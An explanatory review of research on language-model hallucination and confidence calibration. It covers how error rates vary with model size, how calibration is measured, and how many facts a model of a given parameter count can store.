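The mini model made errors about as rarely as the full model, although it answered far fewer of the short questions in SimpleQA correctly. The nano model matched both on concepts but made about twice as many errors on objects and biographies. In the previous generation, o4-mini did much worse than o3 on biographies without web access but slightly better with it.

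A small model could score well on these rates by making fewer claims or leaving out obscure details. OpenAI's charts don't give the number of claims, so they can't show whether the mini model's answers were as informative as the full model's.

Long answers can also often contain at least one error even when the error rate per claim is low. Suppose a biography contains 30 claims and errors occur independently. At gpt-5-thinking's error rate of 3.7% per claim, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.963³⁰, or 68%. At the nano model's rate of 7.8%, the chance is 91%.

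Low hallucination rates on these tests don't carry over to every kind of factual writing either. GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong when it had no internet access, according to a *Nature* article quoted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*.

OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 models on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. It measured how often each model made any factual error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Larger models tended to do better. The blogger ndurner noted in *GPT 5.6 release* that the flagship, Sol, improved on GPT-5.5, while the cheaper Terra and Luna did worse.

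These conversations are unusually hard, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use. OpenAI picked cases in which earlier models had failed, which puts those models at a disadvantage and makes it more striking that the two cheaper models did worse than GPT-5.5. The selection shouldn't favour one new model over another, so it matters less when comparing Sol, Terra and Luna.

### Do errors compound faster in larger models?

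One error in a long answer can lead to others, because a model treats its own earlier words as part of the text it has to continue. If it names the wrong university for a scientist, it may go on to invent colleagues there. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that this effect grows with model size and that larger models are therefore less reliable.

The argument starts by comparing a model with a stronger one, called the oracle, which is usually a larger model from the same family. For each possible next token *x*, the disagreement between them is

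δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M is the model's probability for the token and p_O is the oracle's. If tokens are drawn according to the model's own probabilities, the average squared disagreement splits exactly into two parts:

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

Chakrabarti calls the average of δ the bias and its variance the risk. If a model gives 50% each to two names, while the oracle gives them 90% and 10%, δ is −0.59 for the first name and 1.61 for the second. The average is 0.51, so the squared bias is 0.26, and the risk is 1.21. Most of the squared disagreement comes from the risk, which here reflects the model's 50% chance of picking the name to which the oracle gives only 10%. Once the model writes that name, the rest of its answer has to build on it.

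The bias equals the average surprisal of the model's choices under the oracle minus the model's own uncertainty (its entropy). The model can calculate only its own uncertainty, since the other quantities depend on the oracle. After a first false claim, that uncertainty halved within about one token, while the square root of the risk took three to five tokens to halve. The model may therefore appear confident again while it is still likely to make errors.

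An experiment supports the idea that this risk causes later errors. At risky points, the software replaced the model's probabilities with

q(x) ∝ p_M(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

Here μ is the average of δ, λ sets how strongly to penalise tokens far from that average, and ν keeps the average unchanged. With the best setting for each of six models, the share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. But lower risk can't account for all of this reduction, because the penalty depends on the oracle's probabilities, which also give the smaller model some of the larger one's knowledge.

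The claim about size rests mainly on how errors change within an answer. Chakrabarti had Claude check the claims in long answers from 11 models and fitted a curve to estimate the error rates at the start and end. Degradation is the relative increase:

degradation = (error rate at end − error rate at start) / error rate at start

On FActScore, the starting error rate fell from 97.0% for Qwen3 0.6B to 13.8% for Qwen3 32B, the 7-fold improvement in the paper's summary. The 39-fold increase in degradation is from 5.8% for Qwen3 1.7B to 229.6% for the 32B model. It leaves out the 0.6B model, whose degradation was not statistically significant.

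The 39-fold figure is misleading because degradation has a ceiling that depends on the starting error rate. The 1.7B model starts with 90.1% of its claims wrong, so its error rate can't rise by more than 11% of that. The 32B model starts at 13.8%, so its rate could rise by as much as 625%. Multiplying out the published figures gives the error rates at the end of the answer, and the fitted curves give the change in the odds of an error. LongFact++ is a larger set of open-ended questions:

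| Qwen3 size | FActScore: start → end | Odds multiplied by | LongFact++: start → end | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 97% → 99% | 2.1 | 63% → 72% | 1.5 |
| 1.7B | 90% → 95% | 2.3 | 38% → 57% | 2.1 |
| 4B | 67% → 92% | 5.9 | 27% → 49% | 2.7 |
| 8B | 42% → 69% | 3.1 | 21% → 42% | 2.7 |
| 14B | 16% → 36% | 3.0 | 19% → 34% | 2.2 |
| 32B | 14% → 45% | 5.2 | 11% → 28% | 3.1 |

The larger models make fewer errors at both the start and the end of an answer, except that the 32B model has a higher error rate than the 14B one at the end on FActScore. On both tests, the 32B model's error rate at the end is about as low as the 4B model's at the start, or lower. Measured in odds, errors do build up faster in the 32B model than in the 1.7B one, but by a factor of about two on FActScore, not 39. Above 4 billion parameters, there is no clear trend in how fast errors build up.

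The same problem affects the evidence that one error leads to another. In answers that mixed true and false claims, a false claim raised the chance that the next one was false by a factor of 1.08 in the 0.6B model and 1.71 in the 8B model. But after a false claim, the next one was false 80% of the time in the 0.6B model and only 50% in the 8B model. Measured as an odds ratio, the effect of a false claim grows from 1.4 at 0.6 billion parameters to 2.3 at 1.7 billion, and then only to about 2.4 at 8 billion.

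The risk also shrinks as models grow. It accounts for more of the squared disagreement at 14 billion parameters (49%) than at 1.7 billion (31%) only because the bias shrinks faster. Some of the rise in errors towards the end of biographies may also have a simpler cause. Biographies often open with well-known facts and move on to obscure ones, which a model is more likely to get wrong even if it has made no earlier mistake.

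The best support for Chakrabarti's concern comes from WildHallucinations, a test about subjects that people raised in real chatbot conversations. At the start of an answer, the 32B model's share of correct claims is 44 percentage points higher than the 0.6B model's. By the end, the lead is only about seven points, and roughly 85% of the 32B model's claims are wrong. The larger model was still more accurate over the whole answer, with 37.1% of its claims correct, compared with 16.5% for the smaller one.

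## Are small models worse at judging how likely they are to be right?

After post-training, small models are usually more overconfident than large ones, mainly because they are similarly confident but wrong more often. There is weaker evidence that they are also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and large models often do this badly too. Before post-training, even models with under a billion parameters can be well calibrated, depending on where the confidence score comes from.

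### Four sources of confidence

Researchers get confidence scores from a language model in four main ways:

- Token probabilities are the numbers a model calculates anyway as it writes. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" serves as the confidence in option B. For a longer answer, researchers combine the probabilities of all its tokens, which lowers the score for unusual wording as well as for doubtful content.
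- Agreement among sampled answers requires running the same question many times with some randomness and grouping the answers by meaning. If 35 of 50 answers amount to "Paris", the confidence in Paris is 70%.
- A stated percentage is a number that the model writes when the prompt asks for one. It works with any chatbot, because it needs only text.
- The model's own check uses a second prompt, which contains the proposed answer and asks whether it is true. The probability of the reply "True" is the confidence score, called P(True).

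### Calibration error and discrimination

To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten. If group *b* contains n_b of the *N* answers, then

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in group b − average confidence in group b|

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

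The Brier score combines the two properties in one number. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

Suppose two models give 90% confidence to every answer. Model A is right half the time and Model B is right 85% of the time:

| | Confidence | Right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
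| Model B | 90% | 85% | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.5 |

All the answers fall into one group, so the ECE is the gap between 90% and the accuracy. Model B's ECE is one eighth of Model A's, but neither model's confidence helps a user tell which answers are wrong.

A training method that improves only one of the two measures can also make the other worse, according to *CALIBER* (2026), which trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters to give better confidence scores.

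A good AUROC may mean that a model can recognise hard questions, even if it can't tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a confidence score that depends only on how hard the question is. It reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

Xia and colleagues also compared ten ways of getting confidence scores across 11 models. On PopQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.61 and an AUROC of 0.66, worse on both measures than token probabilities (0.39 and 0.84) and P(True) (0.33 and 0.80). The probabilities the models computed were therefore a much better guide to their errors than the percentages they wrote. The study left out agreement among samples because its new measures rely on comparing repeated answers.

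### Where the belief in larger models comes from

The idea that larger models are better at judging how likely they are to be right comes in large part from a study by the AI company Anthropic. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, calibration improved with size in almost all cases. It also improved when the prompt contained worked examples.

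Kadavath and colleagues then introduced P(True) and had each model judge its own answers. Self-evaluation improved with size on almost every task. Keeping only the answers with a P(True) above 50% raised accuracy, and raised it more for larger models. Larger models did better even though their answers were harder for models of every size to classify as right or wrong, presumably because smaller models made cruder mistakes.

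The researchers also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. The 52-billion-parameter model's predictor, trained on trivia, reached an AUROC of 0.86 on trivia questions but only 0.61 on a test of finishing passages of text. Larger models generally handled such changes of task better.

This is good evidence that size itself matters, since the models shared an architecture and a training setup. But the calibration results depended heavily on format. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse even for the largest model, and P(True) was poorly calibrated without examples in the prompt. Part of the benefit of size may therefore come from understanding better how to answer in the required format.

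*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) also found that calibration error and Brier score fell as models got larger in most model families on tests of factual knowledge. However, the newer Gemma 3 models were less accurate and worse calibrated than the original Gemma models. The Brier score also improves when a model simply gets more answers right, as it does for Model B above.

### Stated confidence is high at every size

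In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested that explanation on 11 post-trained models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and from TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions point towards wrong answers. They gave a whole-number confidence score with each answer. Shen first had to repair TruthfulQA, because the version used listed the right option first in all 817 questions, so a model that always picked "A" would have scored 100%.

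The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. These are the results for Qwen2.5:

| Size | ARC: right | ECE | AUROC | TruthfulQA: right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 22.4% | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.21 | 0.49 | 42.9% | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 3B | 75.0% | 0.23 | 0.55 | 59.0% | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 7B | 87.9% | 0.04 | 0.58 | 69.2% | 0.21 | 0.58 |
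| 14B | 91.8% | 0.02 | 0.66 | 78.5% | 0.13 | 0.63 |

On ARC, the ECE falls from 0.50 to 0.02 as models get larger because their accuracy rises towards their confidence, which is high at every size. Higher accuracy usually comes with a lower ECE, but the 3B model is more accurate than the 1.5B model on ARC and still has a slightly higher ECE, presumably because its confidence is even higher.

Larger Qwen models were a little better at discrimination. Models below 2 billion parameters had AUROCs near 0.5, so their percentages gave almost no information about which answers were wrong. The 14B model reached about 0.65. In the Llama family, AUROC stayed between 0.47 and 0.54 from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Gemma 3 12B is a real example of Model B, since it got 89% of the ARC questions right with an AUROC of 0.51.

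The smallest models can also fail to give a usable confidence score. Llama 3.2 1B followed the requested format only 28% of the time, and Shen's software could recover a score from 72% of its replies. Nearly all replies from the other models were usable.

### What a correction can and cannot fix

If a model is too confident by a predictable amount, software can correct its scores afterwards. The simplest method, temperature scaling, has one setting, *T*. With logit(c) = log(c/(1 − c)) and σ as the function that reverses it,

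corrected confidence = σ(logit(c) / T)

A *T* above 1 pulls confidence towards 50%, and a *T* below 1 pushes it away. Shen chose the *T* that gave the lowest ECE on 200 practice questions from each test. The right-hand columns show what happens to a stated confidence of 90%:

| Model | Best *T* on ARC | Best *T* on TruthfulQA | 90% becomes, on ARC | 90% becomes, on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
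| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.97 | 8.94 | 91% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.24 | 57.8 | 66% | 51% |

A correction that works on school science would therefore leave the same model badly overconfident about popular misconceptions. Adjusting for the task alone isn't enough either. Where temperature scaling was workable, one temperature per task gave an average ECE of 0.155, hardly better than the 0.157 from a single temperature for everything. A separate temperature for each model on each task cut the average to 0.072.

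Shen proved that temperature scaling cannot work for some small models. If every stated confidence is above 50%, then logit(c) is positive, and dividing a positive number by *T* leaves it positive. The corrected confidence therefore also stays above 50%. If the model is right less than half the time, it follows that

ECE > 0.5 − accuracy

whatever the value of *T*. Qwen2.5 0.5B got 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions right, so its ECE could not fall below 0.276. The best temperature reached 0.283. Eight of the 22 combinations of model and test ended up within one percentage point of this limit.

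Platt scaling avoids the problem by adding a constant, *b*: corrected confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b). A negative *b* can pull the result below 50%. Platt scaling reduced the same model's ECE to 0.06.

Shen also proves that, for models of any size, a correction that always turns a higher score into a higher score cannot change the AUROC, because it leaves the answers in the same order. For Gemma 3 1B on ARC, Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.69 to 0.03, but the AUROC remained 0.52. The corrected scores closely matched the model's overall accuracy of a quarter, but barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones. This kind of correction alone therefore can't make confidence a better guide to which questions a small model should pass on to a person.

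Shen's study stops at 14 billion parameters and covers only multiple-choice questions, so it can't show whether much larger models discriminate better.

### Agreement among answers is calibrated at every size

Measuring confidence from sampled answers gives very different results. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on trivia and mathematics. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They call a model semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when the most common answer makes up 70% of the samples, it should be right on 70% of those questions.

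Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Calibration error was no lower in more accurate models.

Pretraining tends to correct token probabilities that are systematically too high or too low, and Nakkiran and colleagues extend this explanation to the meaning of whole answers. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such correction would lower its training loss. They also assume that pretraining finds the improvements that are easy to learn, and their argument doesn't require the model to be large.

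A model can easily learn this kind of improvement only if it can predict, before writing its first word, how its answers will be distributed. To test this, the researchers trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models (0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters) to predict the distribution from the question alone. Calibration was better where the add-on predicted the distribution well. It was worse when the models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, where the final answer emerges only at the end. Base models were underconfident in these cases. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up a smaller share of the samples than its accuracy would justify.

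These results do not contradict those of Kadavath and colleagues, who measured the probability of option letters, because a small model may spread its free-form answers sensibly and still handle lettered options badly. They are also compatible with Shen's results, because writing "95%" is separate from choosing an answer, and pretraining does not directly make the two match.

A small model can be semantically calibrated and still be less accurate than a large one. For example, if it produces many different answers to a hard question, it is calibrated if its most common answer is rarely right. Good calibration doesn't guarantee a high AUROC either, and sampling 50 answers offsets part of the saving from running a small model.

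### Checking one's own answers

A study of P(True) and related methods found no advantage for large models in discrimination. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, had five models write answers to general, academic and medical questions. The models then judged their own answers. Here are the basic P(True) results:

| Model | TruthfulQA: right | AUROC | MMLU: right | AUROC | Medical: right | AUROC |
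|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 0.71 | 56% | 0.62 | 42% | 0.64 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60% | 0.51 | 60% | 0.51 | 40% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61% | 0.73 | 48% | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48% | 0.71 | 38% | 0.67 | 19% | 0.67 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 36% | 0.57 | 35% | 0.67 | 20% | 0.65 |

Accuracy falls sharply towards the bottom of the table, but AUROC does not. The 3-billion-parameter Ministral model got fewer than half as many medical questions right as GPT-4.1, but its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as GPT-4.1's did.

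The method used to score confidence matters as much as the model. On medical questions, gpt-oss-120b's P(True) was no better than chance, but the token probabilities of its answers reached 0.74. Ministral's best medical result across the study's nine scoring methods was also 0.74, from a method that combined several sampled answers with a "none of the above" option.

This evidence on size is weaker than it looks. The five models come from five different families, so differences in training could hide an effect of size. In their main comparison, Kapikiran and colleagues also chose the best of the nine methods for each model using the same questions on which they report results, which makes every model look better than it should.

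Two models with equal AUROCs may not be equally good at judging answers, because each model judges a different set. If small models' mistakes are easier to spot, as Kadavath and colleagues found, small models have an easier task. A better comparison would have every model judge the same answers.

Xia and colleagues tested open models from 7 billion to 123 billion parameters, and their results fall between the two positions. Larger models did mildly better, but the improvement varied with the model family and the source of confidence. At every size, most methods gave nearly the same confidence to answers with different meanings.

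### Uncertainty in long texts

A model that writes a page of text makes hundreds of choices, and no single answer is right. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, therefore compare a model's uncertainty about its own writing with its errors in predicting human writing. A model is entropy calibrated if

average of −log p(text the model wrote) = average of −log p(text people wrote)

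The left side is the model's entropy and the right side is its log loss, which pretraining reduces. In base models with 0.4 billion to 72 billion parameters, the two started out close, but entropy rose as the text grew longer. Text becomes incoherent when entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

Larger models were only slightly better calibrated on prose. The calibration error scaled roughly as (number of parameters)^s, with *s* around −0.05 for Wikipedia articles and stories, so ten times as many parameters would cut the error by only about 11%. For computer code, *s* was about −0.3, so the same increase would halve the error.

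Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model in which one rare token can derail everything after it. If the *i*-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing a token that appeared only once in *m* training examples shrinks in proportion to

m^(1/α − 1)

For prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0, because more training text keeps bringing in new rare words. For code, α is about 1.5 and the exponent is −1/3. Both values are near the measured ones, though three sets of text are too few to confirm the theory.

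Entropy reflects uncertainty about wording and plot as well as facts, so a poor score does not mean that a model misjudges its answers to factual questions. The result is more relevant to how models drift in long answers. It fits Chakrabarti's study, where errors, measured in odds, built up at roughly similar rates in Qwen3 models above 4 billion parameters.

### Post-training raises confidence more than accuracy

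In their study of semantic calibration, Nakkiran and colleagues found that every base model was well calibrated when it answered directly, but many post-trained versions were not. Of three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and one trained to imitate good answers were fairly well calibrated, while one trained further on which of two answers people prefer was much worse. Imitation training still rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text, whereas preference training and reinforcement learning reward the favoured output, which pushes the model to concentrate its probability on one answer.

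Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the effect in a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. They used the probabilities of the option letters on MMLU. The last column divides the ECE after post-training by the share of wrong answers, which is the ECE of a model that is certain of everything:

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | Wrong answers, post-trained | ECE / share wrong |
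|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 31% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 21% | 53% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 27% | 89% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 17% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 42% | about 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 26% | 96% |

The base models show no consistent effect of size. After post-training, the smaller model in each family has a clearly higher ECE, but most of that gap comes from its extra wrong answers. Relative to the highest overconfidence possible, the two sizes are close in every family, while the families differ a great deal. Both Gemma models put nearly all their probability on one option, whether it was right or wrong. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe scoring all four options, but values as high as Gemma's fit only a calculation based on the chosen one.)

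Some of the calibration lost in post-training is easy to recover. Kadavath and colleagues found that dividing a post-trained model's token scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired its calibration on three tests. This fits the idea that post-training exaggerates differences in probability without erasing the information behind them. But Shen's results show that a single temperature doesn't always work when models state their confidence as a percentage.

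Asking models to state their confidence as a percentage did not improve calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options as a proposed answer and asked how likely it was to be right. Three quarters of these answers were wrong by design, so a model that always gave 95% would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.70. The post-trained versions of Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.1 70B had ECEs of 0.68 and 0.41. P(True) had a lower ECE in all six post-trained models, including 0.19 for Qwen3 30B and 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B.

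Post-trained models were also more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when a user appeared to have suggested it. The difference averaged 16 percentage points for P(True) and 18 for stated percentages. It did not vary consistently with model size. For stated percentages, it was larger in the smaller Llama model but smaller in the smaller Qwen and Gemma models. Moving the answer into the user's message is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence in models of any size.

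### Large models are overconfident too

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, most of them large commercial ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They published their analysis plan in advance. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, and their accuracy was 79%.

The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, as people are. This affects comparisons between small and large models, because the same test is harder for a small model. On the easiest question sets, which covered science and reading comprehension, only Llama 3.1 8B was overconfident.

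To separate confidence from knowledge, the researchers built a test called LifeEval. A model learns a person's sex and that the person has reached a certain age, guesses the age at death and gives the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supply the true chance. Nearly all the models made equally good guesses, so differences in ECE came almost entirely from their confidence:

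| Model | True chance of being right | Stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 60% | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 72% | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53% | 80% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54% | 64% | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 53% | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 64% | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54% | 57% | 0.03 |

The larger Llama model was more overconfident than the smaller one. The clearest difference was between models trained for long reasoning and the rest. The five reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04, while the six others averaged 0.15. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same base model, so size can't explain why R1's ECE was a quarter of V3's.

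Models without reasoning training also adjusted their stated confidence too little to the question's difficulty. Across all the models, the true chance of being right rose from 10% for a one-year margin to 92% for a 20-year margin, while stated confidence rose only from 34% to 81%. The correlation between stated confidence and the true chance averaged 0.94 in the reasoning models and 0.48 in the others.

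## How many facts can a model of a given size store?

Under ideal training, a language model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model with a billion parameters can therefore hold at most about 40 million facts of 50 bits each. Real models store far less, because most facts appear too rarely in their training text and much of their capacity goes to other things. They lose rare facts first, and the smaller the model, the more common a fact has to be for the model to keep it.

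### Measuring knowledge in bits

Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit of information, and choosing among *D* equally likely options takes log₂ *D* bits. Nobody knows how many bits of knowledge a real web page contains, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people and picked their details at random:

| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
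| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Degree subject | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

They turned these details into short biographies, trained models from scratch on nothing else, and measured how much uncertainty remained. For each detail,

bits stored = log₂(number of possible values) + log₂(probability the model gives to the right value)

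A model that has learned nothing about someone's birth city gives the right city a probability of 1/200, so it stores 0 bits about it. A model that gives the right city a probability of 50% stores 6.64 of the 7.64 bits needed to identify one of 200 cities. The model's capacity ratio is the total number of bits it stores divided by its number of parameters. The total includes the bits for everyone, plus a smaller amount for storing which names exist.

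*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) uses a counting argument to set an upper limit on how much a model can store per parameter. A model with *W* parameters of *b* bits each has 2^(*bW*) possible settings. There are *V*^*K* ways to assign one of *V* answers to each of *K* questions, and the model needs a different setting for each assignment. So *bW* ≥ *K* log₂ *V*, and a model with 16-bit parameters can't store more than 16 bits per parameter.

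### What it takes to reach 2 bits

In practice, models reached about an eighth of that limit. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about up to 10 million invented people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in varied sentences, the best models stored just over 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3. The number and width of the layers made little difference.

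The models could use most of this knowledge. After training on questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half. The varied sentences were essential, because models trained on only one fixed text about each person can recite it but almost never answer questions about it.

Capacity falls when conditions are less favourable. Some of these figures come from applying the reductions that Allen-Zhu and Li report to their base results:

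| Condition | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Each fact appears 1,000 times | 2 |
| The same, compressed to 8 bits per parameter after training | 2 |
| The same, compressed to 4 bits per parameter after training | 0.7 |
| 1,000 times, mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts per layer | about 1.5 (of total parameters) |
| Each fact appears 100 times | 1 |
| 100 times, with seven eighths of the text junk | about 0.05 |
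| The same, with a marker at the start of useful text | about 0.5 |

The junk consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, who each appeared too rarely for a model to learn anything about them. Junk that repeated the same few facts did no harm. A marker helps because the model can learn from it which texts are worth remembering. Developers could get a similar effect by starting each page with the name of its website.

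The mixture-of-experts model used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token but stored nearly as much knowledge as a dense model with the same total number of parameters. The amount of knowledge a model can store therefore depends more on its total parameter count than on how many parameters it uses per token.

The 4-bit compression result matters for small models because people often compress them that far to fit them on a laptop. But Allen-Zhu and Li used only one compression tool, on models that were already storing nearly as much as they could. A model may lose less if it stores much less than 2 bits per parameter or if its developers trained it with compression in mind.

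### Why another experiment found 3.6 bits

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The researchers trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings of 64 tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits and a whole string carried 704. If a trained model's predictions allow a string to be compressed to 500 bits, the model has memorised the other 204 bits. The researchers kept adding strings until the total number of memorised bits stopped rising.

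The two experiments measure different things. Random strings contain nothing to understand, so Morris and colleagues counted every bit that helped a model reproduce a particular sequence. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts and ignored the wording around them. Their models also had to link each name to its details in a way that worked in many sentences. The figure of 3.6 bits is therefore better for estimating how much text a model can memorise word for word, and the figure of 2 bits for estimating how many facts it can use.

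Training time may also explain some of the difference. Morris and colleagues' settings imply that the model trained on each string tens of thousands of times when the dataset was about as large as the model could hold, compared with 1,000 times for each biographical fact.

Numerical precision made little difference in this experiment too. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

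### From bits to facts

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters holds 2 billion bits. Dividing by eight gives 250 million bytes, or 250 megabytes, and dividing by 50 gives 40 million facts of 50 bits each. The same arithmetic for other sizes gives:

| Parameters | Maximum knowledge | Facts of 50 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 250 megabytes | 40 million |
| 8 billion | 2 gigabytes | 320 million |
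| 32 billion | 8 gigabytes | 1.3 billion |
| 405 billion | 101 gigabytes | 16 billion |

Fifty bits is a generous size for a fact, since all the details about one of the invented people take slightly fewer bits than that. If every fact appeared only 100 times in training, all the numbers would halve.

Allen-Zhu and Li make a rough guess that a model with 7 billion parameters could store all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. They estimate the combined length at 20.5 billion words and assume that these contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than 0.7 bits per word.

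In an early study of real facts, *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated a lower capacity. They trained models on entries from Wikidata and from a table of 10 million companies, and found that the number of facts a model could memorise rose linearly with its size. Extrapolating, they estimated that memorising all 15 billion facts in Wikidata would take 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. That is about 67 parameters per fact, compared with 25 for a 50-bit fact at 2 bits per parameter. Their largest model had only 500 million parameters, so the estimate is for a model 2,000 times larger than any they trained.

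### Why real models store far less

Developers train models on ordinary text rather than lists of facts. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, such a model can memorise only 3.6 gigabytes. In their experiments on web text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then memorised less of each passage and learned more of the patterns that many passages share.

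Those patterns include grammar and reasoning skills, which take up capacity that could otherwise store facts. Lu and colleagues found that a model memorised fewer facts when they trained it to classify sentences at the same time.

Models also store some facts twice, once in each direction. In the same study, learning a company's legal representative and learning which company that person represents took as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts.

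Reference works make up a tiny share of the training text. Wikipedia supplied less than 0.1% of the tokens used to train OLMo 2, according to *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). Gu, Lyu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text to see how much models would learn. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the text, but recalled about 80% of their details when they made up 40%. At 20%, it still learned almost nothing after seeing each biography about 200 times.

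### Why rare facts are lost first

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten such documents and over 55% of those with about 10,000. People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with few such documents, so those questions were not simply harder.

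To test for causation, the researchers removed the relevant documents for some questions and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents.

Accuracy on rare facts improved slowly as models grew. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions about rare facts. Giving models a relevant Wikipedia passage helped much more than any realistic increase in size.

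Gu and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing a model to someone packing a knapsack, who takes the items that are most valuable for the space they use. Suppose that a fact accounts for a share *f* of the predictions a model makes in training. Using one bit of capacity on that fact lowers the model's average error by about *f* bits. The model could instead use that bit to predict web text better. If the error on web text falls with capacity *M* as A/*M*^α, where A and α are constants, one more bit lowers it by αA/*M*^(α+1). Storing the fact is worthwhile only if

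*f* > αA / *M*^(α+1)

A small model still has a lot to gain from learning general patterns, so only common facts are worth the space. As the model grows, it gains less from general patterns, and rarer facts become worth storing. Gu and colleagues measured an α of 0.283 on web text, so the theory predicts that the minimum frequency a fact needs to be learned falls with model size with an exponent of 1.283. In their experiment, the exponent was 1.152, which means that a model ten times larger learned facts about 14 times rarer.

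A model can learn more facts when some are deleted from its training text. When Gu and colleagues kept only half of a set of real Wikipedia biographies and showed each remaining one twice as often, a model with 410 million parameters learned four times as many facts.

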